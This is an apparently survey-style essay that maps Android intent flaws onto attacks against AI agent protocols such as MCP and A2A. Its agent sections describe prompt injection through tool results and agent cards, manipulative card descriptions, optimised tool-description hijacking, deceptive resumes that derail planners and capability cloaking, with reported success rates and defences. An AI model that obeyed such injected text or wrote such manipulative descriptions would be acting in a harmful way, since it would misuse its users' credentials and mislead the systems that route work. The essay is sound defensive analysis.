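# Attacks on messages between AI agents, compared with flaws in communication between Android apps

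## How Android apps and AI agents pass messages

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools and sending messages. Many of those messages go to agents that other people built and that have different permissions. Anyone who can forge, redirect or insert text into such a message can try to steal data or use an agent's permissions in ways its owner never intended. Android apps have exchanged messages under similar conditions since 2008, and security researchers have measured the flaws in those exchanges since 2011. We can use their findings to examine which of Android's flaws recur among agents and which of its defences still work there.

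### Apps, permissions and intents on Android

Android isolates apps from one another because some may be untrustworthy. For example, a phone's owner may install a banking app and a free game by an unknown developer, and the game must not be able to reach the bank account. Each app therefore runs in its own process under a low-privilege user ID, and by default it can open only its own files (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011, *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android*).

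An app also starts without access to the sensitive parts of the system. Its developer lists the permissions it needs in the manifest, the app's configuration file, and Android grants them to each app separately. In 2011, Android had four permission levels. Any app that requested a "normal" permission received it automatically. A "dangerous" permission needed the user's approval at installation, and a user who refused could not install the app. "Signature" permissions went only to apps signed by the developer who had defined the permission, and a fourth level was available to apps that the phone's manufacturer had installed.

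Android lets apps send each other messages so that each app does not have to do everything itself. A restaurant review app, for example, can have other apps show a restaurant's location on a map, open its website and call it. These messages are called intents. An intent names an operation and may carry data. Chin and colleagues liken it to a remote procedure call packed into a single object that specifies what to run and with which arguments.

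Intents can be explicit or implicit. For example, when a user taps a street address in a contacts app, the app can send an explicit intent that names Google Maps as the recipient, and Android will deliver it only to Google Maps. Or the app can send an implicit intent, which describes the operation (show this address on a map) and leaves Android to find an app that declares that it can handle it.

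An intent is received by a component, one of the building blocks of an app. Activities are the screens that a user sees. Services work in the background, for instance to download a file. Broadcast receivers pick up announcements sent to many apps at once. Content providers are databases that other apps address directly instead of by intent. By default, a component takes intents only from its own app. A developer can open it to other apps by setting a flag in the manifest, which makes it an exported component. In the Android version that Chin and colleagues studied, giving the component an intent filter was enough to export it.

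An intent filter is the part of the manifest that lists which implicit intents a component can handle, by action, type of data and category. An image editor might list the action "edit" and data of any image type. According to Android Developers' *Let other apps start your activity*, the system copies these filters into a catalogue when the user installs the app, and checks the catalogue whenever an app sends an implicit intent. To match, a filter must contain every action, category and data type in the intent, though it may also contain others. When several activities match, a dialog lets the user choose, unless the user has already set a default. In 2011, when several services matched, Android picked one at random.

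Intent filters route messages but give no protection, and Chin and colleagues warn developers that the filters "are not a security mechanism". A sender can put almost any action on an intent, or bypass the filters by naming the component. On the receiving side, any app can claim to show maps, even if it does so badly. To protect a component, the developer has to leave it unexported or require callers to hold a permission. How much a permission protects the component depends on its level. Android grants the permission for disabling the device only to apps with the same signature as the operating system, so few apps can call a component that requires it. A component that requires a normal permission is practically open, since every app that requests such a permission gets it.

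### Agents, tools and the protocols between them

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models that act for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In its example, a user asks for a text file summarizing what recent emails say about an event. The model calls a search tool, reads the results, retrieves the emails that look relevant and calls a tool that writes the file. The model works out each step from the request and the earlier results instead of following a sequence programmed in advance.

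A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on that text. In *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues (2025) trace the usual technique to function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. To use one, the model writes a call in a fixed format, which conventional code parses and executes.

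At that point every framework still described its tools in its own way. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format. It spread fast, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. MCP calls the user's AI application the host. The host connects to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and usually hold the credentials those tools need. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the host then requests a list of tools from each server and receives a name, a free-text description and an input schema for each tool. It merges the lists into one registry and shows that to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation.

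The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host responsible for security. According to its *Architecture* (2026), the host controls the connections, obtains the user's consent and enforces policy. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not see the whole conversation or the other servers.

MCP connects an agent to its tools. For connecting one agent to another, Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and its version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, boils it down to four objects:

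- the agent card, a file in which an agent advertises its skills, its addresses and the way to authenticate;
- the task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed";
- the message;
- the artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

The protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so a client cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. An orchestrator, an agent that distributes work among others, therefore has to rely largely on the card. Ghumare advises developers that the sample requests on a card are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because a routing agent reads them when it decides which agent to send work to.

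### One order through two agents

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the two protocols with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The example below assumes the ingredient is tomatoes and follows the order from the start.

1. The owner asks the restaurant's agent to get tomatoes in before the evening.
2. The agent calls a tool on an MCP server that fronts the restaurant's inventory system. The server uses its own credential to look up the stock and returns the figure.
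3. The agent reads the agent cards of several suppliers and settles on one.
4. It sends that supplier's agent an A2A message. Under the A2A specification a message has a role and one or more parts, and a part can hold text, a file reference or structured data. The supplier's agent opens a task.
5. The supplier's agent calls a tool of its own, say a stock database behind another MCP server. The restaurant's agent sees none of this.
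6. There are no tomatoes of the kind requested, so the supplier's agent pauses the task and proposes a substitute. Once the restaurant's agent accepts, it returns an artifact with the price and the delivery time.

Two more protocols then handle the checkout and the proof that someone authorised the payment. This chain from user to agent, agent to agent, and agent to tool is standard, and the A2A project's diagram shows the same sequence.

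Two features of this transaction matter for security. First, neither side shares its credentials. The restaurant's side keeps the key to the inventory and the supplier's side keeps the key to the stock database, so the supplier's agent, by design, uses its credential at the request of strangers who do not have it. Second, the message in step 4 carries a role. A2A has only two roles, "user" and "agent", and in Ghumare's sample client the requesting program labels its own message "user". The label marks one side of the exchange but does not show that a person wrote the words, or that the restaurant's owner would recognise them.

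### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security researchers call the danger in that arrangement the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler kept in a system directory and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and staff had given it a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could store them there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

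A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in the file's directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the system directory, but some people had legitimate access to that too. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct until the compiler received its licence. Hardy argues that the compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file.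 Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, objects that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who can only pass capabilities to the compiler cannot pass it the billing file, because the user never had a capability for that file.

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. Researchers call this permission re-delegation when the authority is a permission that a phone's user granted to an app.

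Prompt injection is a newer problem in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The source may be a web page, an email or a calendar entry. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) wrote in March that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in such content.

Christodorescu and colleagues show that a model could not work properly if it disregarded every instruction it came across. In their example, an agent is asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track work. It opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both, as the user would have wanted. Text on the page has changed the agent's task, as it does in an attack. Tool descriptions also affect what an agent does, since it learns from them how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues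 distinguish welcome changes from hostile ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing even where the text came from.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem overlap, but prompt injection is a way of steering an agent, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority the agent uses once steered. An attacker gains little by injecting an agent that holds no credentials or private data. An agent can also be a confused deputy without any injection, if it grants an ordinary request from someone who has no right to the result. Better resistance to injected text would not prevent this.

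### What corresponds to what

The parts of the two systems line up as follows.

| Android | Agents | What they have in common | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Agent message | Carries a request and data to another program | Fixed code reads an intent; a model reads an agent message |
| Intent filter | Agent card | Advertises what the recipient handles, on its developer's word | Android applies a fixed matching rule; a routing agent may judge by the card's prose |
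| Exported component | Callable agent or tool | Other programs can start it | The component's steps are in its code; an agent works out its steps as it goes |
| App permission | Tool credential | Opens a protected resource | Android ties the permission to one app; the credential usually sits with the MCP server and may serve many callers |
| Operating system | Agent framework | Delivers messages and keeps the parties apart | One system runs under every app on the phone; two companies' agents may share no framework |

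The second row is the closest fit. A supplier's card can overstate the agent's skills, just as an app can falsely claim to show maps. A digital signature on the card proves only that nobody altered it after publication. MCP has a similar problem with tool annotations, which are labels a server can use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only. During the design review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. To address this, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Chin and colleagues gave the same warning about intent filters fourteen years earlier, although MCP's designers wrote it into the specification from the beginning. They also chose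 cautious defaults, so a client should assume that an unlabeled tool can cause damage.

The last row is the loosest comparison and an important one. Android runs underneath every app, and an app cannot opt out of it. An MCP host has comparable duties in principle, but it is itself an application, and the protocol does not specify how it uses its model or what it does with the text that servers send back. The restaurant and the supplier have no common host. Christodorescu and colleagues add that Android checks permissions at a boundary where the operation has a clear meaning, such as an app's call to a protected service. Many agents have no such boundary. Some operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about keystrokes that specifies which purchases are acceptable.

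### Typed fields and free text

The first row shows the most important difference. In the contacts app example, the intent has an action, "show on a map", and a field with a street address. Months earlier, a developer wrote the code that takes the address from that field and looks it up. If someone had replaced the street name with an instruction to forward the whole address book, the map app would search for a place of that name and fail to find one, because the field's content cannot become an operation.

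The supplier's reply about the tomatoes contains a price, a delivery time and perhaps a paragraph about the substitute. The reply goes into the same context as the owner's original request and the tool descriptions, and the model reads all of it as text. If the paragraph about the substitute contains an instruction, nothing forces the model to respect a marking that separates that instruction from the owner's order. Hardy's compiler was less vulnerable because the user could choose which file it damaged but could not make it do a different job.

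Agent protocols do have some typed fields. An MCP tool call names its method and its tool, and its arguments follow a schema. For remote servers, the July 2026 version of MCP also puts the method and tool name into the HTTP headers, so that a gateway can authorise a call without parsing its body. A tool call therefore closely resembles an explicit intent, and a server that is conventional code will treat the arguments as an Android app treats an intent's data. The resemblance fails for the call's result, which enters the model's conversation, and for tool descriptions and any A2A message whose recipient is a model. Structured data helps only to a limited extent, because the model still reads the words in a field labelled "comment". The July version also passes some bookkeeping through the model. A server that has to remember something between calls can give the model a handle, which the model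 copies into its next call.

Android's typed messages are still not safe. Chromium's *Android IPC Security Considerations*, guidance for the programmers who build the Chrome browser, warns that any app can send Chrome an intent, that the data may be malicious or malformed, and that merely unpacking it can expose a vulnerability. The remedy is to validate each field before other parts of the browser use it. Ordinary code can do this, for example by rejecting a number that is out of range, and it will do so every time. But developers often use another model to judge whether a paragraph of free text contains an unwanted instruction, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if such a check is right 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for inputs in the one per cent it gets wrong.

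This suggests that Android's problems are likely to recur among agents when they stem from who may send a message, who receives it, or whose authority is used to act on it. These questions hardly depend on how the recipient reads the message. Defences that inspect message fields should transfer poorly, except where a tool call passes typed arguments.

These are predictions only in a loose sense, because they were inferred from a comparison, mostly after researchers had published attacks on agents, and nobody registered them in advance. In hindsight, it is easy to pick the Android flaws that have a counterpart and ignore the rest. A match therefore shows that the older analysis fits the newer system, which helps anyone defending it, but is far from enough to show that someone who had read the Android papers in 2023 would have foreseen what happened. Agent failures with no Android counterpart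 should count as much as the matches.

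## Choosing the recipient: intercepted intents and misleading agent cards

Implicit intents and agent cards both rely on possible recipients to describe themselves, so an attacker who writes a suitable description may receive a message meant for another app or agent.

### How another app receives an implicit intent

To receive another app's implicit intent, an attacker needs an app on the phone whose filter lists the intent's action, categories and data type. Chin and colleagues point out that this app can then read all the data in the intent. The sender of a broadcast can prevent this by requiring recipients to hold a permission, but in 2011 Android offered no such protection for intents that start activities or services.

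Broadcasts are the easiest intents to intercept because they go to every matching receiver. An eavesdropper can read a copy while the intended recipients get theirs. A single receiver whose filter lists every possible action, category and data type could listen to all the unprotected broadcasts on the phone, and neither the sender nor the user would notice. Chin and colleagues call this broadcast theft. Android delivers "ordered" broadcasts to one receiver at a time, and each receiver may change the result it passes on or stop the broadcast. The order depends on a priority number that each receiver's developer chooses, so an attacker can choose a high one, read the message first and cancel it.

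In activity hijacking, an intent that should open a screen in one app opens a screen in the attacker's app. The attacker may copy the data and pass the intent on to the legitimate app, or imitate the screen that the user expects. Chin and colleagues describe an app whose donation button sends an implicit intent to open a payment form. A fake form could collect the payment details, and Android did not show which app a screen belonged to.

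Activity hijacking is the only one of these attacks that the user has a fair chance of noticing, because a dialog appears when several activities match the intent. But an attacker can give the malicious app a confusing name, or make it useful enough, for example as a working web browser, that the user sets it as the default and never sees the dialog again.

The user gets no such warning of service hijacking, because Android chose between matching services without asking. The attacker's service can keep the data and falsely report that it has finished the job, without even starting it.

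An attacker who intercepts an intent can gain access as well as information. Some intents let their recipient read or write data in another app's database, and a "pending intent" lets whoever holds it act with the permissions of the app that created it.

### What ComDroid found in 100 apps

Chin and colleagues built ComDroid, a tool that examines an app's code without running it, to find out how often developers left such openings. ComDroid disassembles the compiled code, follows each intent from its creation to the call that sends it, and records whether the developer named a recipient, set an action or any flags, and added extra data. It warns if an implicit intent can be sent with no permission required of the recipient, or only one that is easy to get.

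ComDroid's analysis follows calls between methods only one level deep and does not distinguish between the two branches of an if-statement. If an app names the recipient in one branch but not in the other, ComDroid treats the intent as explicit and misses the flaw.

Chin and colleagues ran ComDroid on 100 popular apps, half of them paid and half free. It detected 1,013 intents that another app might intercept and 401 components that another app might call. On average, about 40% of the intents in an app were implicit.

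They then picked 20 of the apps at random and checked all 181 warnings by hand. They read the disassembled code, used the apps and, where necessary, wrote and tested attack code. The results for the sending side were as follows.

| Kind of interception | Apps with at least one warning (of 100) | Warnings in the 20 checked apps | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity hijacking | 97% | 105 | 16 |
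| Broadcast theft | 44% | 14 | 3 |
| Service hijacking | 19% | 5 | 0 |

The 97% includes every app with at least one open intent, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. On average, only 27.7% of the intents that started an activity were open to hijacking. Developers were more careless with broadcasts, and none of the apps with a broadcast warning had restricted those broadcasts in any way.

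The manual check confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in 12 of the 20 apps, including those on the receiving side. An attacker could exploit 20 of these vulnerabilities without the user's help. The other 14, all activity hijacks, required tricking the user. Chin and colleagues classed another 16 warnings as harmless bugs and could not judge 25 others without knowing what the developer had intended.

Of the remaining 106 warnings, only six were mistakes by ComDroid. The other 100 pointed to real openings, but an attacker could use them to cause nothing worse than a nuisance, such as switching on a flashlight. ComDroid can detect that another app could receive a message, but not whether that matters. If an app sends the user to a website, a hijacker usually gains nothing by opening a different page, unless the user expects to enter payment details there. Many developers also leave intents open on purpose,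 so that their apps work with whichever map or browser the user prefers.

A later and more precise tool, Epicc, showed that some of ComDroid's warnings were false alarms. In *Effective Inter-Component Communication Mapping in Android with Epicc*, Octeau, McDaniel and colleagues ran both tools on nearly 1,200 apps, and ComDroid flagged 32% more places in the code than Epicc did. They examined a random subset by hand and found that the differences were either false alarms, some of them in code that the app could never reach, or flaws that Epicc described more exactly. In 838 popular apps, Epicc still counted 17,293 openings for activity hijacking, 5,122 for broadcast theft and 1,351 for service hijacking. The researchers did not check how many of these were serious.

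Chin and colleagues trace many of the flaws to developers who made up an action name unique to their app and mistook it for an address, although any other app could list the same name in a filter. One Korean bus app broadcast bus information to its own components this way, so any app on the phone could work out where the user was. Android made this mistake easy by using the same kind of message within an app and between apps. Chin and colleagues separately reviewed ten financial and commercial apps and found them generally well secured, but even among these, one opened a bank's login page with an implicit intent and three used an action name to reach a background service.

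### How a card's text reaches the orchestrator

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, set out how an orchestrator finds and calls an agent under A2A:

1. The user gives the orchestrator a task and the addresses of one or more providers. A2A does not prescribe where the addresses come from. Someone may have configured them by hand or taken them from a registry, and every provider can publish its card at the same standard location on its own domain.
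2. The orchestrator requests the card from each provider.
3. It parses the cards and copies their free-text fields into the model's context window, the text that the model works from.
4. The model decides whether to call one of the agents.
5. The chosen agent does the work and returns the result.

An attacker's words enter at step 3, before the orchestrator has sent anything to the attacker's agent. Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, and its free text is in the name, description, provider details and list of skills. Each skill can have its own description and sample requests.

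Some systems shortlist agents before the model reads any cards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes orchestrators that query a registry for a skill and then rank the agents by a numerical measure of how similar their descriptions are to the task. In these systems, the wording of a description affects both whether the model sees the card and how the model interprets it.

An attacker can try to outdo rival agent cards by writing a longer or more flattering description. Android's intent filters mostly didn't allow this, because a filter either matches an intent or doesn't. The nearest equivalent on Android is the priority number for ordered broadcasts, which developers also set themselves. In terms of what the user sees, A2A discovery is closer to service hijacking than to activity hijacking, since an orchestrator can fetch the cards, choose an agent and call it without human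 review.

### Agent cards on the public internet

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000. Agents that companies use only internally would not appear in such a search.

Two annotators independently read all 310 cards and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for cryptocurrency analysis, and its description included an instruction, amid ordinary marketing copy, for other systems to recommend this agent first. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious, which suggests that boastful advertising is hard to distinguish from manipulation. The annotators judged only the text, so a dishonest agent with a modest card would have counted as benign.

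From these cards and earlier research, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues derived ten kinds of manipulation in three groups. The first steers the choice of agent, for instance through instructions to the orchestrator or unsupported performance figures. The second misrepresents what the agent can do, for instance by listing skills that look harmless individually but allow more when combined. The third is used to get past automated checks with disguised characters, padding or misleading addresses.

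They also built SECCARD, which screens cards before an orchestrator uses them. It first checks that the card follows the A2A format. Fixed rules then flag features such as invisible characters, superlatives and skills that do not fit the agent's stated purpose, and a separate language model assesses what the text means. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can cause a wrong verdict but cannot make it do anything else.

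Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as the judge. They took 60 benign cards from their collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, detecting 97.0% of the altered cards with a false-positive rate of 1.7% (one of the 60 originals). The weakest model, Mistral Nemo, detected 33.7%. On another 260 cards, which a language model had written from scratch to contain attacks, the nine models' detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

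Cards as they occur in practice were harder to classify. On the original 310, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards, which would make it useless for admitting agents automatically. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not test whether the altered cards would have misled an orchestrator, or how well SECCARD would detect cards from an attacker who kept revising them until they passed.

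### How easily a description sways the choice

Experiments on tool selection suggest that small changes to a description can sway a model's choice. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and changed only the description of one. They presented each pair in both orders because position alone made a large difference. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. When they added one sentence that praised the tool and urged its use, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each used it more than seven times as often as the original. A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times. Some edits worked on only one model. Mentioning a famous company made GPT-4.1 more likely to use a tool but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

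This kind of preference does not necessarily harm the user. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) notes that no choice between equivalent tools is wrong. But an attacker can exploit the same preference to promote a tool that is not equivalent.

Agent cards seem to work the same way. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose agent cards for 106 flight-booking requests. In 89.6% of cases, the models picked a card whose description repeated the same text three times. They picked a card with a positive description over one with a negative description about 98% of the time. But they favored shorter names, picking the card with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. The trials were small, and the models are now old.

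Attackers can also optimise a description instead of guessing which wording will work. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ToolHijacker, which develops the text on one model and uses it against another. Text developed on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded against GPT-4o in 96.43% of attempts on one benchmark. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to keep instructions separate from data, did not stop the attack.

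In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) showed an agent eleven cards, one genuine and ten altered lookalikes. Averaged over several models, the agent failed to identify the genuine card in about 82% of trials. This figure overstates the attack's effectiveness, because an agent choosing at random would have failed in 91%. The experiment does show that the models could find little in the cards to tell the original from the copies.

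A misleading description can do damage even if the orchestrator never chooses the agent behind it. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a planner reads the descriptions of all available agents and then divides up the task. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, the most harmful change to a single description cut the success rate from 84.31% to 37.25%, with everything else left the same. The altered text changed how the planner split up the work and what it asked of the honest agents, which then carried out a bad plan. On Android, by contrast, an app's intent filter does not change the contents of an intent that goes to another app.

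Even a short label can affect an orchestrator's choices. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, each labeled with the model behind it, and one of the subagents had a harmful goal. Swapping the model-family labels without changing the models nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. The orchestrators included recent models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, so the weakness is not limited to the older models in the other experiments.

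These percentages can't be compared with ComDroid's. Chin and colleagues counted the places where apps in use were open to attack, whereas most of the agent researchers measured how often an attack succeeded in a system they had set up themselves. The closest match to ComDroid's survey is the search for public agent cards, which found one clear case of manipulation. There is good evidence that a description can steer an orchestrator, but so far little evidence that many people are publishing cards to do this.

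### Explicit addresses and registries

The simplest remedy on Android is to name the recipient. Chin and colleagues advise developers to use explicit intents for all communication within an app, and for private data wherever possible. For existing apps, they propose that Android try to deliver an implicit intent within the sender's own app before offering it to other apps. This would have removed 106 warnings across the 100 apps. In the 20 apps they checked by hand, it would have fixed nine harmless bugs but only two of the 34 vulnerabilities.

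An orchestrator can likewise work from a fixed list. If the restaurant's agent orders tomatoes only from three suppliers that the owner has approved, another agent cannot win the order with a more persuasive card. But the restaurant's agent also cannot discover a fourth supplier, and enabling such discovery is a main reason to publish agent cards.

The addresses on the list also have to be correct. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who puts a forged card on a domain whose name closely resembles the real one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the real domain and replaces the card there. A fixed list then leads the orchestrator to the attacker's card.

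A registry can take over the work of vetting agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a central registry is simple to run but creates a single point of failure. Several linked registries are more resilient but need a common way to search one another. With either design, protection depends on what the operator checks. Yu and colleagues report that the Google and Amazon cloud marketplaces review an agent's implementation and compliance but have no rule against sweeping claims in its description.

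Sweeping claims are common elsewhere too. Yu and colleagues had a language model sort 32,000 agent descriptions from three public marketplaces, including OpenAI's GPT Store. At least 23.35% contained material unrelated to the agent's function, inputs, outputs or conditions of use. Much of this is presumably just advertising, but it means a manipulative description would hardly stand out.

### Signed cards

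A2A lets a provider sign its card cryptographically. A client that knows the provider's public key, and requires a signature made with that key, can then detect a forged or altered card. Accepting any valid signature gives much less protection, because the owner of a lookalike domain can sign a card too.

Signatures are optional in A2A, and experience with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) suggests that this is risky. ACP also lets developers decide whether to enforce signatures on messages, and Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) found in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that less strict configurations allowed tampering and data theft.

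Even with strict enforcement, a signature is no evidence that a card's claims are true. A tomato supplier with no van can sign a card that promises delivery within the hour. Li and colleagues tested a more dangerous version, which they call capability cloaking, where an agent's card looks harmless but the agent has hidden functions. None of the systems they tested detected it in any trial, and scores on ordinary tasks fell, from 0.872 to 0.595 in the healthcare scenario. This is not very surprising, since A2A is designed to hide an agent's inner workings from its clients. Li and colleagues call for "capability attestation", meaning verifiable evidence of what an agent can do, but they did not build a system that provides it.

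Android used signatures successfully for a narrower purpose. A developer who protected a broadcast with a signature permission could be sure that only apps signed by the same developer would receive it, without relying on anything the recipient claimed about itself. Agents can get the same benefit by accepting cards only from partners whose keys they already hold. Signatures therefore make it much safer to use a fixed list of partners, but they do little to help an orchestrator choose among unfamiliar agents.

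### Removing text that the choice does not need

An orchestrator that must choose among unfamiliar agents can at least limit how much of their descriptions it reads. Yu and colleagues built a filter called DescGuard, which rewrites each description before the planner sees it. The filter keeps the provider's statements about the agent's function, inputs, outputs and conditions of use. It removes claims of unlimited ability and anything about how the planner should plan or what other agents should do. In their tests, this restored performance to close to normal. Mao and colleagues likewise found that hiding identity labels helped more consistently than the other two defences they tried.

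Both measures make agent descriptions more like Android's intent filters, which have a few fixed fields and no room for persuasion. They also share the filters' weakness, because an agent can still put a specific false claim about its abilities in a permitted field, and DescGuard cannot check it.

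## Accepting requests without checking who sent them

Naming the recipient protects the sender of a message but not the recipient, which may still get messages from programs its developer didn't expect.

### Intent spoofing

Chin and colleagues call it intent spoofing when a malicious app sends an intent to an exported component that is not meant to receive intents from that app. If the component acts on every intent it receives, the attacker can trigger its action at will. A developer who exports a component on purpose, as in a map app, can prepare it for requests from unknown apps. Components exported by accident are more dangerous because their developers wrote them as if only the same app could call them.

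The damage a forged message can do depends on the type of component that receives it. Broadcast receivers often pass commands and data on to other parts of their app, so a forged message can reach those parts too. An activity usually just opens a screen, which is annoying but harmless. But some activities change stored data as they open, or return private information to the app that opened them. A malicious app could also open another app's settings screen, where the user might change settings without noticing which app they belong to. Services tend to depend more heavily on the data they receive and offer callers more functions to misuse.

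Developers could also make this mistake with system broadcasts, which Android sends to announce events such as the phone finishing its start-up. Registering a receiver for one of these events made the receiver public, so other apps could send it messages directly. Developers might overlook this because only the operating system may put the event's name on a broadcast. But another app could send a message without the name, and a receiver that did not check for the name would react as if the event had happened.

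Chin and colleagues found this flaw in "ICE: In Case of Emergency", an app that lets paramedics read a phone owner's allergies, medications and emergency contacts from the locked screen. Two of its receivers listened for system broadcasts without checking the name of the broadcast they received, and others received the app's internal notifications through public broadcasts. Another app could use these receivers to temporarily remove ICE from the locked screen, making it useless in an emergency. The Korean bus app that broadcast its users' bus information also accepted such information from any app, so an attacker could have put fake stations and arrival times on its map.

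### How many apps exposed components

ComDroid, the tool that produced the interception figures, also looks for components that other apps can call with no permission or with one that is easy to get. It found the following in the same 100 apps.

| Kind of spoofing | Apps with at least one warning (of 100) | Warnings in the 20 checked apps | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity launch | 57% | 19 | 0 |
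| Broadcast injection | 56% | 31 | 13 |
| Service launch | 14% | 3 | 1 |
| System broadcast without a check of its name | 13% | 4 | 1 |

Exposed activities caused warnings in the most apps, but none of the 19 warnings that Chin and colleagues checked by hand revealed a vulnerability. Broadcast receivers were the main weakness. Half of them were open to other apps, and 13 of the 31 injection warnings identified a flaw an attacker could exploit.

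In the 20 checked apps, the receiving side accounted for only 57 of the 181 warnings but 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit without tricking the user. In this small sample, careless receiving was less common than careless sending but more dangerous.

A later system, IntentDroid, tested running apps instead of analysing their code. It looked for eight types of vulnerability that arise when an app uses an incoming message without first checking its fields, and found 150 vulnerabilities in 80 of the most popular apps. It caught 92% of the flaws that a security expert found in a manual audit. Its count can't be compared directly with ComDroid's, because the two tools looked for different things, but it shows that popular apps had the problem too.

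### Exported by default

Many of these flaws came from Android's default in 2011, which exported any component with an intent filter unless the developer opted out. Developers who used a made-up action name to address internal messages had to add such a filter to the component for it to receive them. This mistake could therefore let an attacker both read and forge an app's internal messages.

Chin and colleagues would have preferred separate channels for messages within an app and messages between apps. Since that would not have helped existing apps, they also proposed that Android export a component only if at least one of these conditions held:

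- the developer had set the export flag;
- its filter specified a type of data;
- its filter listed a protected system event;
- its filter listed one of Android's standard actions;
- it was the screen that opens when the user starts the app.

This would have removed 50 warnings across the 100 apps. In the 20 apps they had checked by hand, it would have removed five vulnerabilities and one bug, and it broke none of those apps.

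Cozzette, Lingel and colleagues at Harvey Mudd College and The Aerospace Corporation had less success when they built a similar rule into Android. Their 2013 paper, *Improving the Security of Android Inter-Component Communication*, reported on 497 of the most popular free apps. In 344 of them, ordinary Android exported components that the modified version kept private. The team picked 20 of the 344 at random and crashed 14 by sending intents that lacked something the component expected or contained an invalid value. Four of the 20 seemed to expose functions meant for internal use. The most worrying was PayPal's app, which let another app prepare a payment of any amount to any recipient and skip every screen except the final confirmation.

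The new rule stopped 10 of the 14 crashes, but it also broke features in all 20 apps that the team examined for side effects. These features included in-app purchases, push messages, home-screen widgets and receiving text messages. The two teams' rules differed, which may partly explain why this result contradicts Chin and colleagues' result. The 2013 team suggested two exceptions that it expected to solve most of the problems. Android would still export a component if a permission protected it, or if its filter accepted anything besides the app's own action names.

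Chin and colleagues' rule for senders, which tries the sender's own app first, worked much better. It prevented 60 of 62 misdirected messages and broke nothing in the 20 apps the team tried. Keeping a message inside the app rarely causes problems, whereas a component that starts refusing calls may block legitimate callers.

Cozzette and colleagues also thought the word "filter" misled developers, because explicit intents bypass the filter. They recommended that Android apply the filter to explicit intents from other apps as well.

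### What later versions of Android changed

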